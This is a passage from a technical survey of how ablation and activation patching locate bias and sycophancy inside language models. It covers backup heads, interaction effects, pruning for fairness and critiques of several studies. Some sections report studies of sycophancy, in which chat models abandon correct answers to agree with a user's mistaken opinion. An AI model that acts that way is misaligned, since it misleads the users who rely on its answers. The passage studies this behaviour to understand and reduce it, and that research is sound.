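Head 9-9 ranks first by denoising but twelfth by noising. A single ablation is even more misleading for head 9-6, which promotes the correct name. Replacing its output in the normal sentence *raises* the margin by 0.473, as though it were an opposing head, evidently because the rest of the model more than compensates for its loss.

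Denoising has the opposite weakness. Heads 8-6 and 5-5 rank first and second by noising but contribute almost nothing when researchers copy their outputs into the run with unrelated names. Head 5-5 helps other heads use the fact that "John" occurs twice, and no name occurs twice in that run. Removing the interaction from every score would therefore fix the problem with noising but understate the role of heads like 5-5.

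Interactions between groups of heads can be just as large. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the IOI circuit's 26 heads, the margin fell by 4.75. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, and the smaller intervention did more damage on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. For two groups $A$ and $B$, the effect of replacing both is

$$\text{NIE}(A \cup B) = \text{NIE}(A) + \text{NIE}(B) + \text{xINT}(A, B),$$

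where the last term is the interaction between the groups. With the circuit intact, replacing the other 118 heads lowers the margin by 1.44. With the circuit already gone, it *raises* the margin by 1.08. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, −2.52. The same 118 heads help the correct name in one case and the wrong name in the other, so the question whether they support the behaviour has no single answer.

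Comparing the effect of ablating two components together with the sum of their separate effects helps show how they are related. If one supplies the other's input, the joint effect is smaller than the sum, because removing the second does less damage once the first is gone. If they do overlapping work, the joint effect is larger. In the Greater-Than task, ablating the MLPs of layers 1 and 2 separately lowers GPT-2 small's score by 0.374 and 0.517, while ablating them together lowers it by 1.107. The extra 0.216 suggests that each partly compensates for the loss of the other.

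In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) argue that medical researchers often treat interactions as a nuisance when they can be informative, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues take the same view of language models. They cite a study in which alcohol seemed to cause a stomach infection in younger people and to prevent it in older ones. An average over all ages would hide both effects. In studies of bias, a large interaction is a sign that a head's effect depends on the prompt or on other heads, although it doesn't identify which ones.

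### Backups that don't step in

If a backup head takes over from the name movers, removing the backup should do more harm once the name movers are gone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this for each of the eight official backups. They replaced the backup's output first in a normal run, and then in a run where the three name movers' outputs had already been replaced.

| Backup head | Resembles a name mover in the intact model | Effect with name movers intact | Change once they are gone |
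|---|---|---|---|
| 10-10 | Yes | 0.11 | −0.02 |
| 10-1 | Yes | 0.11 | +0.02 |
| 9-0 | Yes | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| 10-6 | Yes | 0.18 | +0.10 |
| 9-7 | No | 0.34 | +0.03 |
| 10-2 | No | 0.05 | +0.26 |
| 11-9 | No | 0.05 | +0.07 |
| 11-2 | No | −0.36 | +0.60 |

When the name movers are removed, the effects of three of the four heads that most resemble them barely grow, so these three are better described as weaker name movers that are always active. Head 10-2 behaves more like a typical backup, and its effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11-2 gains the most, but it does so by switching from opposing the correct name to supporting it.

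These results are consistent with the evidence that the eight heads compensate as a group. Gong and colleagues found that the heads' combined direct effect grew by 1.11 logits, and that the model lost 0.57 logits when the heads were prevented from changing. The changes in the table sum to about 1.06, ignoring interactions among the backups. Head 11-2 accounts for more than half of that sum and head 10-2 for another quarter. The usual account therefore seems to hold for the group, but it seems wrong about several of the individual heads.

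The two studies also used different measurements. Gong and colleagues set the name movers to zero and recorded what each backup wrote, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues copied in outputs from another prompt and recorded how much worse the model performed without each backup. A backup could write more without its removal hurting performance more, if other heads compensate for it in turn. The copied outputs might also keep some backups inactive, because they contain an unrelated name and the presence of any copied name might be enough to suppress a backup. Neither study tests this.

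A score for one head can miss that head's role, as the constructed head K shows. Noising K in the nurse run lowers the margin by 0.12, and denoising it in the engineer run raises the margin by 0.12, so its individual interaction is zero. But its interaction with P is $1.32 - 0.36 - 0.12 = 0.84$, so only an experiment that changes both heads can reveal that K is a backup.

### Damage from the ablation itself

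The arithmetic so far assumes that ablating a head only removes that head's contribution. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which replacing an output can harm a model. Deletion removes information about the prompt that later components need. The other, which they call spoofing, inserts misleading information that may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or put the model into a state that never occurred in training.

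To separate deletion from spoofing, they searched for the constant output that keeps the model's predictions closest to the originals. A constant contains no information about the prompt, so substituting it deletes as much information as zero ablation does. Any additional damage from zero ablation must therefore come from spoofing. They tested the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation.

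By this measure, about 89% of the damage to task performance from zero-ablating a typical component does not come from lost information. But most components matter little for IOI, and the proportion may be lower for the few that matter more. Like mean ablation, substituting the best constant fails to detect a head that favours "she" by the same amount after every prompt.

Patching avoids artificial values such as zero, but it can still combine natural values in unnatural ways. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a circle in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural states fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. They also found that three common intervention methods produce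 states outside the model's usual range in practice.

Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if it doesn't affect later computation, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. In the pernicious case, the intervention may produce the behaviour the researcher predicted but through the wrong mechanism, which would falsely confirm the hypothesis. Grant and colleagues constructed small examples in which this happens, but they don't establish how often it happens in language models. Whether a departure matters also depends on the claim, since one that never reaches the output can't mislead a researcher about the output but may still mislead them about a layer in between.

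Ordinary coding errors can matter just as much. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) audited existing code for ablating single heads in GPT-2 small and found that it removed part of every head's contribution instead. A layer computes a separate result for each head, then mixes the results before adding them to the residual stream. The code set a slice of this mixed output to zero. Huang compared it with a corrected version on a task of copying words from a repeated sequence. The effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads didn't overlap.

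The choice of score can also hide an effect. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying problems right and none of the arithmetic problems that Huang used as a comparison. Removing a head can't lower an accuracy of zero, and near 100% it may make the model much less confident without changing any answers. The constructed example would have the same problem if a researcher counted only how often the model prefers "she". Removing P lowers the margin from 1.32 to 0.96, but the model still prefers "she", so the count doesn't change. The margin itself, or a log-probability, would show the difference.

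Huang also tested whether large drops were specific to the task. He selected the five most important heads using half of the copying problems and measured them on the other half. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers, so their importance is unlikely to be an accident of selection. But removing them also harmed arithmetic, and the additional harm to copying was not clearly greater than for random heads ($p = 0.078$, and $0.274$ in a larger rerun). A reproducible large drop can therefore still reflect general damage. The additional harm to copying was clear in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model.

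### What each result supports

The table below is for a researcher who ablates one head, H, in the nurse run and records the average margin. It applies if the code removes the right output and the score has room to rise or fall.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large drop | The margin on these prompts depends on H's usual output while the other heads are free to respond. | H may carry grammatical gender or the subject of the sentence rather than a stereotype. It may only supply another head. An unnatural activation may have damaged the model, and a damaged model has a margin near 0. | Ablate random heads in the same layer. Test "My sister said that", where "she" is correct. Repeat with a different replacement value. |
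| No change | The average margin doesn't depend on H while the other heads are free to respond. | H may produce most of the bias and have a backup. H may itself be a dormant backup. Effects may cancel out between prompts, or damage from an unnatural activation may offset a real effect. | Measure H's direct effect. Look at individual prompts. Ablate H together with suspected backups. |
| Rise | With H's usual output in place, the model shows less of the bias on these prompts. | H may oppose stereotypes, or temper every confident prediction. It may even promote the bias, if the other heads overcompensate for its loss as they do for name mover 9-6. An unnatural activation may also have pushed the margin up. | Check whether H's direct effect is negative. Test the sister prompt. Repeat with a different replacement value. |

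## What happens to stereotypes and sycophancy when the suspected parts are removed?

D'Souza, whose group ablations barely changed stereotyped output, also ablated neurons in GPT-2 small one at a time. The sentences came from StereoSet, a benchmark that gives each sentence a stereotyped ending, an opposite ending and an irrelevant one, such as "The Hispanic is usually dirty", "clean" or "paper". Each neuron's score compared its activity on the stereotyped word, $a_s$, with its activity on the opposite word, $a_o$, and the irrelevant word, $a_r$:

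$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a_s}{a_o} + \frac{a_s}{a_r}\right).$$

The highest score was 707,766, which D'Souza takes as a sign of highly specialised "bias neurons". But a ratio also becomes huge when its denominator is close to zero. A neuron with an activity of 0.5 on "dirty" and 0.00001 on "clean" gets a score of about 25,000, whether or not it affects the prediction.

D'Souza then set the 100 highest-scoring neurons in each part of the model to zero, one by one, and measured how much the log-likelihood of the stereotyped word fell. ("Neuron" here means one coordinate of the embeddings, of a head's output or of an MLP layer's output.)

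| Part of GPT-2 small | Mean reduction | Largest reduction | Ablations that made the stereotype likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.01% | 0.71% | 51% |
| Attention heads | 0.01% | 0.25% | 42% |
| MLP layers | 0.03% | 0.38% | 41% |

The thesis gives three different figures for the largest effect: 2.38% in its text, 0.71% in its table, and 0.03% in its conclusion. The last is the highest of the three means, not the largest effect. The discrepancy doesn't change the result, because all the reported figures are small.

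D'Souza infers that stereotypes arise from "highly redundant circuits". The figures fit that explanation, but they would fit equally well if these neurons had nothing to do with stereotypes. Disturbing an irrelevant neuron should raise the likelihood of the stereotyped word about as often as it lowers it, so the many increases aren't evidence of neurons that restrain stereotypes either. The test also measured only the stereotyped word, so an ablation that made "dirty" and "clean" equally less likely would count as a reduction even though the bias margin stayed the same.

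The group ablation has a similar weakness. D'Souza chose about 400 neurons whose removal left a classifier unable to tell stereotyped sentences from their opposites. Zeroing such neurons changed the share of examples in which the model preferred the stereotype from 55.97% to 55.85% in GPT-2 small, and from 58.22% to 57.68% in Llama 3.2 1B. That is about 5 of the 4,229 examples in GPT-2 small and 23 in Llama, and D'Souza doesn't report the effect of zeroing random neurons on this test. A classifier trained on GPT-2's embeddings, before any head had run, was also as accurate (73%) as one trained on the heads' outputs. The classifier may therefore have recognised unpleasant words like "dirty", in which case the neurons it relied on needn't influence which word the model predicts.

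### Redundant, or only spread out?

If ablating single components barely changes a bias, the components that produce it may have backups, or many components may each contribute a little. Suppose a bias margin of 2.0 comes from 100 heads that add 0.02 each. If the other heads' contributions stay the same, removing one head lowers the margin by 1% and removing ten lowers it by 10%. If the 2.0 comes instead from one head with a full backup, removing either head leaves the margin unchanged, and removing both eliminates it.

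Joint ablation distinguishes the two cases. For a set of heads $A$, let $E(A)$ be the fall in the margin when a researcher removes all of them together, and $E(h)$ the fall when only head $h$ is missing:

$$\rho(A) = \frac{E(A)}{\sum_{h \in A} E(h)}.$$

A bias that is only spread out gives a ratio of 1. Backup heads push the ratio above 1, as in the IOI task, where Gong and colleagues found 1.9 for the name movers and their backups. The ratio falls below 1 if the heads oppose one another, or if they lie along one path that breaks when any of them is removed. D'Souza's single and group ablations used different neurons and different scores, so they can't be used to calculate this ratio. The thesis therefore gives no reason to prefer redundancy to a thinly spread bias as an explanation.

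### Do sycophantic heads back each other up?

*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compares joint and separate ablations and reports a group of interchangeable backup heads. The study used Gemma-2-9B-it, Google's 9-billion-parameter chat model. The model responded to 948 situations that create pressure to agree, such as a manager who presents misleading results and asks for a sign-off. Prompts told it to play one of three agreeable characters: a warm one who wants harmony, a charming one who wants approval, or an anxious one who avoids conflict. A neutral character served as a baseline.

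The researchers zeroed each of the 96 heads in six of the model's layers, one at a time, and measured the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after. Any change in the prediction raises this score, so it would rise if an ablation changed the start of a reply from "That's so kind" to "It's so lovely", even if the reply was no less sycophantic. The experiment therefore shows which heads affect how the model plays these characters, but not which heads make it agree.

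Of the 96 heads, 26 disturbed the warm character's output at least 1.5 times as much, on average, as the other two characters' output. No head was selective for the charming or the anxious character. Removing the ten top-ranked heads together had at most 4.4% of the effect of removing a full layer. The table shows five of the pairs that Jain and colleagues tested on the warm character.

| Heads removed | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Ratio | Researchers' label |
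|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22-9 and 22-3 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 1.74 | Synergistic |
| 26-6 and 22-9 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 1.51 | Synergistic |
| 22-9 and 18-5 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.28 | Redundant |
| 22-10 and 22-11 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.24 | Redundant |
| 22-3 and 18-5 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.16 | Redundant |

They conclude that heads 22-10, 22-11 and 18-5 can substitute for one another. But if 22-10 and 22-11 were backups for each other, removing both should do more damage than the sum of their separate effects, and it did much less. The separate effects sum to 0.019, so at least one head has an effect of 0.0095 or more by itself, over twice the joint effect. Removing the second head evidently undid most of the disturbance from removing the first. Heads that push the prediction in opposite directions would produce this pattern.

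The choice of KL divergence creates a further problem, because it grows roughly with the square of a small disturbance. Suppose that removing two heads shifts the logits by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, and that neither head influences the other. With $D$ for the KL divergence and $F$ for a matrix that depends on the model's probabilities,

$$D(\delta_1 + \delta_2) \approx D(\delta_1) + D(\delta_2) + \delta_1^\top F\, \delta_2 .$$

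If the two shifts are the same, the last term doubles the total and the ratio is 2. If they are unrelated the ratio is 1, and if they are exact opposites it is 0. Every ratio in the table lies between 0 and 2, so heads that don't interact could have produced them. The ratios may show which heads push in similar or opposite directions, but they aren't evidence of backup or cooperation. The logit of an agreeing answer minus that of a disagreeing one would be a better score, since independent effects on it are nearly additive.

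Jain and colleagues also report a head, 30-7, that they found only through ablation. Six measures of its behaviour, including how widely it attends, how much of its attention falls on the description of the character, and the size of its output, showed nothing unusual. Yet it had the highest "specificity ratio" of all the heads, at 13 to 23. This ratio divides the effect of zero ablation, which sets a head's output to zero, by the effect of mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average. A high value therefore means that the average is a good replacement, probably because the head writes much the same thing every time, but the researchers interpret it as a sign that an average can't replace what the head carries. Comparing the characters gives better evidence, since ablating 30-7 disturbed the warm one 2.34 times as much as the others. The case does illustrate that a head can matter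 even when its attention pattern looks ordinary.

### The heads that carry a user's opinion

*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measures agreement itself. The researchers gave multiple-choice questions about science and medicine to three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 families. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly alone but got wrong when the user added a mistaken opinion, such as "I believe the answer is (B)".

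They then ran the prompt with the opinion and replaced one head's output at the last position with its output on the plain question. This is noising, since the prompt with the opinion is the one that produces the sycophancy. Let $\Delta$ be the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the user's answer. The head's score is the share of the opinion's effect that the patch reverses:

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}.$$

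A head could also score high because it helps select an answer, whatever the reason for the choice. Chen and colleagues therefore included a control that stated no opinion and swapped the letters of two answers. The correct answer then had a different letter, so the model's answer should change too. In Llama, heads from layer 17 onward had similar scores in both experiments ($r = 0.85$), so they probably retrieve answers in general. Some heads in earlier layers, which the researchers call opinion heads, mattered only when the user had stated an opinion.

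Because of how the questions were chosen, the models agreed with the user 100% of the time before any intervention. The second column gives the agreement rate after patching the top-ranked opinion heads together. The last two columns give the largest gain and the largest loss from zero-ablating one head at a time, and the two may come from different heads.

| Model | Agreement after patching | Largest gain in accuracy despite the opinion | Largest loss on plain questions |
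|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% (4 heads) | 44 points | 6 points |
| Mistral-7B | 18.6% (10 heads) | 16.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23.0% (10 heads) | 17.8 points | 5.3 points |

In Llama, removing a single head can restore the correct answer to nearly half the questions, so other heads don't fully compensate for its loss. This fits the expectation that self-repair is weakest for early, specialised heads. In Mistral and Gemma, more heads carry the opinion. Twenty patches in Gemma reduced agreement to 13.1%.

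The gains in accuracy call for some caution. Every answer started out wrong, so any disturbance could only improve the score, and a small change in the logits can flip a close answer. Ablating random early heads would show how much of the gain comes from this, but Chen and colleagues don't report such a control. The small losses on plain questions suggest, though, that general damage isn't the main cause.

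Patching and ablation ranked the opinion heads differently. Patching changes only the part of a head's output that depends on the opinion, while zero ablation removes the head's entire output. Suppose one head carries most of the opinion but also helps the model read the question, while another carries less of the opinion and does little else. The first would rank higher by patching, but the second could rank higher by ablation, because Chen and colleagues ordered heads for ablation by adding up accuracy with and without the opinion, which penalises side effects. Patching is therefore better for identifying which head carries the opinion, and ablation for identifying which head a developer could remove with acceptable side effects.

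The opinion heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's answer rather than the answer itself. When the researchers copied a head's output from one trivia question into an unrelated one, an opinion head raised the probability of the first question's wrong answer only about a fifth as much as an answer-retrieving head did. This fits the pointer explanation, since a pointer would have little to refer to outside its own prompt. The heads also don't depend on exact wording. Eight of the top ten in Llama stayed the same when the user described the answer ("the lightest and most abundant element") without naming it.

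The overlap fell to four of ten when the user only asked "Are you sure?". Some heads that had worked against agreement when the user proposed an answer now helped the model abandon its correct answer. Chen and colleagues suggest that these heads suppress the original answer. Their main evidence is that a classifier can read that answer from the output of several of the heads. This evidence shows that those heads encode the answer, but not that they lower its score. A direct-effect calculation could test whether they do.

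Chen and colleagues also looked at the base version of Llama, before its training as an assistant. Seven of its ten strongest early heads were also among the ten strongest in the chat model. The chat model's top ten averaged a score of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model, while the late answer-retrieving heads hardly changed. Assistant training apparently strengthened an existing route for the user's opinion.

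### Political stance in whole layers

The evidence on political stance is much coarser. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) asked four chat models (Gemma-3 4B and 12B, Qwen3 4B and 14B) to rate their agreement with 239 policy statements, and with reworded versions of them, on a scale from 1 to 7. Turning a statement into the passive should leave the rating unchanged, and adding "not" should reverse it. Among pairs where the model took a clear position on both versions, the rating was on the wrong side of the scale in 0% to 27% of cases, depending on the model and the type of rewording.

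Huang and colleagues looked for where the change in rating arises by copying internal values from the model's run on the original statement into its run on the reworded one, always at the last position. Copying the output of a whole layer in the middle or later part of the model restored the original ratings best. Copying only the output of a layer's attention heads or only that of its MLP restored them much less, and in the larger models it mostly moved ratings toward neutral.

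Part of this result follows from the method. A layer's output here means the residual stream after that layer, which includes everything earlier layers have added. After the final layer, the stream completely determines the rating, so copying it must restore the original rating exactly. How early the restoration begins can show when the information reaches the last position, but not which component put it there.

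For the two larger models, the patching also covered only negated and opposite statements, and only pairs in which the model had correctly reversed its rating. These experiments trace how a model responds correctly to a change in meaning. They do not test why a model leans left or right, or isolate a single head. The shift toward neutral still matters for audits, because a test that counts neutral answers as unbiased would score the patch as removing a political lean, when it may only have weakened the model's response to the statement.

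### "Us", "them" and damage to the model

Some of the effect of removing larger sets of parts may simply be damage to the model. Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, patched connections between components in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. They used 660 prompts such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so", along with versions that replaced "We" with "They". Their bias score is the probability of happy words among the most likely next tokens minus the probability of unhappy ones.

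They ranked the connections by using gradients to estimate how much the score would change if each connection carried its value from a prompt with "abc" in place of "liberals". The ranking uses absolute values, so a connection that lowers the score can rank as high as one that raises it. Patching the top of the list may therefore remove opposition to the bias along with the bias itself. The table compares patching the top 1% of connections with patching the same number of random ones.

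| Model | Fall in bias score, selected connections | Fall in bias score, random connections |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| GPT-2 Large | 14.8% | 5.7% |
| Llama-2 7B | 26.4% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 35.6% | 9.9% |

These effects are much smaller than the study's most striking figure. Removing the top 5% of connections cut the total attribution score by roughly 90% or more in most cases, but deleting the highest-scoring items from a list always reduces the total sharply, whatever happens to the model's behaviour.

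Patching the selected connections reduced the bias score two to four times as much as patching random ones. General damage can't explain the difference, because patching the random connections did more harm to the prediction of ordinary text. In GPT-2 Small, perplexity rose by about 440 for the selected connections and by more than 1.5 million for the random ones. In Llama-2, the increases were about 6,300 and 8,000. But even an increase of 440 leaves GPT-2 Small nearly useless, since its normal perplexity on this kind of text is below 30. Prama and colleagues therefore present the patching as a diagnostic test, not as a way to debias a model.

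It is less certain that the selected connections carry a bias between groups. The score measures how cheerful the continuations are for one kind of prompt, not the gap between "we" and "they". Under the study's formula, "they" prompts scored higher than "we" prompts in all four unpatched models (0.293 against 0.277 in GPT-2 Small). The expected gap did appear when the models wrote 30-token continuations, where GPT-2 Small averaged 0.227 for "we" and 0.168 for "they". A patch that made every continuation less cheerful would lower the bias score without necessarily narrowing that gap.

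Further training also suggests that the connections do something more general. After Prama and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small to treat the groups more equally, 98% of its 300 top-ranked connections were the same as before. If the training worked, the less biased model still uses those connections, so they may handle positive and negative tone whichever group the prompt mentions. In Llama-3, by contrast, none of the top 300 connections for "we" prompts were the same after this kind of training.

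### Removing heads to make a model fairer

Engineers often prune a model, permanently removing parts it can do without, to make it smaller and faster. Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers*, used pruning to reduce bias. Their method, FASP, has a model continue prompts that mention different groups and rates how toxic each continuation is. If $T_g$ is the toxicity for group $g$ and $\bar{T}$ the average over all groups, then

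$$\text{bias} = \sum_g |T_g - \bar{T}| .$$

FASP removes each head in turn and records how much the bias and the perplexity change. It protects the heads that matter most for predicting text, which are about 30% of all heads in most models. It then prunes the remaining heads whose individual removal lowered the bias most. Zayed and colleagues report the following reductions in gender bias, with only slightly worse language prediction.

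| Model | Reduction in gender bias |
|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 19% |
| GPT-2 | 19.5% |
| GPT-Neo, two sizes | 39.5% and 34.7% |
| GPT-J | 23% |
| Llama 2 | 8% |

Two controls show that the choice of heads matters. Pruning random heads often ruined the model, and pruning the heads that mattered least for prediction didn't reliably reduce bias. But the bias measure doesn't distinguish heads that make the model treat groups differently from heads that only make it more toxic. Suppose continuations about two groups have toxicities of 0.6 and 0.8, for a bias of 0.2. If pruning halves all toxicity, the values become 0.3 and 0.4 and the bias falls to 0.1, although continuations about the second group are still a third more toxic.

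FASP also scores each head individually. Zayed and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of removing several heads isn't the sum of their separate effects, but they consider scoring them individually effective in practice. It would fail for a head with a full backup, because the head and its backup would both score zero and FASP couldn't distinguish them from heads that do nothing.

Dasu, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Pruning*, search over whole sets of heads to avoid this problem. Testing every set is impossible, since even the 144 heads of GPT-2 small allow $2^{144}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$. Their search starts from a random set $s$ and repeatedly adds or removes one head, looking for a low value of

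$$\text{cost}(s) = \epsilon \cdot \text{bias}(s) + (1 - \epsilon) \cdot \text{perplexity}(s),$$

where $\epsilon$ sets the relative importance of fairness. The procedure, simulated annealing, sometimes accepts a worse set so that it doesn't get stuck on the first good one. Running a large model on each candidate would take minutes, so the researchers trained small neural networks to predict the bias and perplexity from the list of removed heads.

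Attention Pruning reduced gender bias by up to 40%. In four of six models, removing the heads it selected left the model both fairer and better at predicting text than earlier methods did. If heads acted independently, scoring each one separately should already identify nearly the best set to remove, so this advantage is indirect evidence that interactions matter. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the methods also differ in how they trade bias against perplexity and in how many heads they may remove. The search also doesn't show why removing a particular set reduces bias. The set may contain a source of bias together with its backup, or a head whose removal happens to offset a bias from elsewhere.

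Pruning may not carry over to new settings, either. *Breaking Down Bias* (2025) reports that a model pruned to reduce racial bias in financial decisions improved much less in commercial transactions. Pruning neurons generally worked better than pruning whole heads, but both became less effective as the range of situations widened. The researchers conclude that models represent racial bias partly as a general concept and partly in context-specific ways. A head that seems to be the location of racial bias in loan decisions may therefore have little to do with racial bias in price negotiations.

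### When one bias falls and another rises

A head that increases one bias may reduce another. Zayed and colleagues tested this by pruning heads from three small models to reduce gender bias alone. Bias about race, nationality and sexual orientation fell as well, but in DistilGPT-2 religious bias rose slightly. In that model, the heads' scores for gender and religion were negatively correlated, so removing a head tended to increase religious bias if it reduced gender bias. Age bias also rose slightly after researchers removed heads from CLIP's image encoder, but both increases are too small to establish that any head was reducing a second bias.

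Improvements across several biases are more common. Dasu and colleagues report that pruning for gender bias reduced other biases by up to 65%. Zayed and colleagues found that one of GPT-2's 144 heads, number 136, was among the 20% with the most influence on each of the five biases they measured. Different biases may share a mechanism, but the study scored all five from differences in toxicity, so a head that makes the model's language harsher in general could also rank highly on each.

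### Does successful removal show where a bias was?

If removing a head eliminates a bias without obvious damage, there is still reason to doubt that the bias was in that head. In research on factual knowledge, Hase and colleagues could change a fact by editing layers other than those where causal tracing, a form of activation patching, had located it. A successful edit therefore doesn't show where the fact was stored. This argument applies less strongly to ablation, because their experiments rewrote weights to insert a new fact, which gives a researcher more freedom than deleting a head.

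Removing a head that favours "she" equally after every prompt weakens the model's preference for "she" after "The nurse said that", but it also makes "he" more likely after "The engineer said that". A test that uses only nurse prompts would miss the second effect. A lower bias score after a deletion is therefore weak evidence of where the bias is located, unless the researcher also checks prompts where the bias should point the other way or where the favoured answer is correct.

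The opinion heads in Llama come closest to passing such checks. They mattered when the user stated an opinion and much less when only the answer letters changed, and removing one did little harm on plain questions. But these heads carry the opinion, and the tendency to defer to it may lie in the later heads that act on it. Chen and colleagues tested only wrong opinions. If the user had been right and the model mistaken, the same heads would presumably have carried the correction. A model without them might be less sycophantic only because the user's opinions, right or wrong, affect it less.

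## How far do the answers depend on the prompts and the measure of bias?

Six of Chen and colleagues' top ten opinion heads in Llama were different when the user only asked "Are you sure?" instead of stating an opinion. Any head's score depends on the contrasting prompt, on how researchers measure the output, and on what they substitute for the head's own contribution. Changing one of these choices can change which heads in the same model seem responsible for a bias.

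### Stated gender or stereotype?

Vig and colleagues and Chintam and colleagues both replaced "nurse" with "man" in their profession prompts, so the parts of the model they identified may carry gender in general, not just stereotypes. *Dual Debiasing* (2025) separates stereotypical cues from factual ones and argues that a fair model should keep the factual ones. Testing a few more word swaps would help to distinguish the two kinds of cue.

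| Change to the prompt | Stereotype | Stated gender |
|---|---|---|
| "The nurse said that" → "The man said that" | Changes | Changes |
| "The nurse said that" → "The engineer said that" | Changes | None in either prompt |
| "My sister said that" → "My brother said that" | None in either prompt | Changes |
| "My brother, a nurse, said that" → "My brother, an engineer, said that" | Changes | Stays male |

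A head that responds only to occupational stereotypes should matter when "engineer" replaces "nurse" but not when "brother" replaces "sister". A head that responds only to words with a fixed gender should matter for the second swap but not the first, though it would also score highly when "man" replaces "nurse". A head that matters for the first two swaps probably carries gender regardless of which kind of word it comes from.

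Nurses and engineers also work in different places, so the set should include pairs that share a setting, such as "nurse" and "surgeon". With enough occupations, a researcher could check whether a head's effect grows with how strongly people associate each job with women.

Veloso and Schütze (2026) built a large benchmark along these lines in *GKnow*. The gender in its prompts comes from a pronoun, a name, a word such as "woman" or "sister", or a stereotype. They searched for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 7B. In Llama, the circuit for stating the gender of a stereotyped subject, such as "the nurturing person", fully reproduced the model's performance at stating the gender that goes with a pronoun. A shared question format can't explain all of this overlap, because circuits for stating a gender recovered an average of 77% of the model's performance on other prompts that asked for a gender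 and 73% on prompts that asked for a pronoun.

They then zeroed the 50 neurons that contributed most to Llama's stereotyped answers. The table shows how the model divided its probability among the expected gender, the opposite gender and a neutral word such as "they".

| Prompts | Neurons | Expected | Opposite | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | Intact | 67.7% | 28.9% | 3.4% |
| Stereotyped | 50 zeroed | 47.0% | 23.8% | 29.2% |
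| Factual | Intact | 91.5% | 7.2% | 1.3% |
| Factual | 50 zeroed | 79.9% | 12.4% | 7.8% |

Veloso and Schütze conclude that stereotypes and factual gender are severely entangled, but how badly the ablation failed depends on the score. The probability of the expected answer fell by 21 points on the stereotyped prompts and 12 on the factual ones, so the ablation seems to have affected the stereotype more. But on the stereotyped prompts, the lost probability went to neutral words, not to the opposite gender. The logarithm of the ratio between the expected and opposite probabilities, which corresponds to the bias margin, fell only from 0.85 to 0.68 on these prompts, compared with a fall from 2.55 to 1.86 on the factual ones. (These values come from average probabilities, so they only approximate the average margin.) By this measure, the ablation damaged factual gender more than the stereotype.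 Zeroing only the top ten neurons slightly raised the stereotyped value, to 0.88.

### One set of predictions, three scores

A small invented case shows how scores can disagree. After "The nurse said that", a model gives "she" 60%, "he" 20% and all other words 20%. A researcher removes one of three heads at a time and computes the margin, the proportional change in the ratio of "he" to "she" that Vig and colleagues used, and the KL divergence:

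$$D = \sum_w p(w)\,\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities before and after the removal.

| Head removed | "she" | "he" | Other | Margin | Change in ratio | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% | 20% | 1.10 | | |
| A | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0 | +2.00 | 0.10 |
| B | 30% | 10% | 60% | 1.10 | 0 | 0.33 |
| C | 72% | 8% | 20% | 2.20 | −0.67 | 0.07 |

Head A produces the whole bias, head C opposes it, and head B only makes pronouns more likely. KL divergence ranks B first because it measures any change in the output, and it can't distinguish A from C because it is never negative. The raw probability of "she" also ranks B first, since it falls 30 points for B and 20 for A.

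The ratio correctly gives B a score of zero, but equal and opposite changes in the margin change the ratio by different amounts. Removing A lowers the margin by 1.10 and raises the ratio by 2.00, while removing C raises the margin by 1.10 and lowers the ratio by only 0.67. If a single head had A's effect on one prompt and C's effect on another, its average effect on the margin would be zero, but the average change in the ratio would be +0.67. A researcher using the ratio would count the head as a source of bias.

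Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, used KL divergence to locate a subtle form of bias. They had GPT-4 rewrite requests for help with workplace documents in two versions, one with features that linguists have found more often in women's language, such as hedges ("maybe") and "we" instead of "I", and one that was more direct. Replies to the first version tended to be simpler and less formal. To locate the cause in Llama 3.2 3B, they ran the first version, replaced one layer's activations with those from the direct version, and measured how much the next-token prediction changed. The mean divergence was 6.4 to 6.6 in layers 0 to 7, 5.9 at layer 15 and 5.4 at layer 22. They conclude that the early layers matter most.

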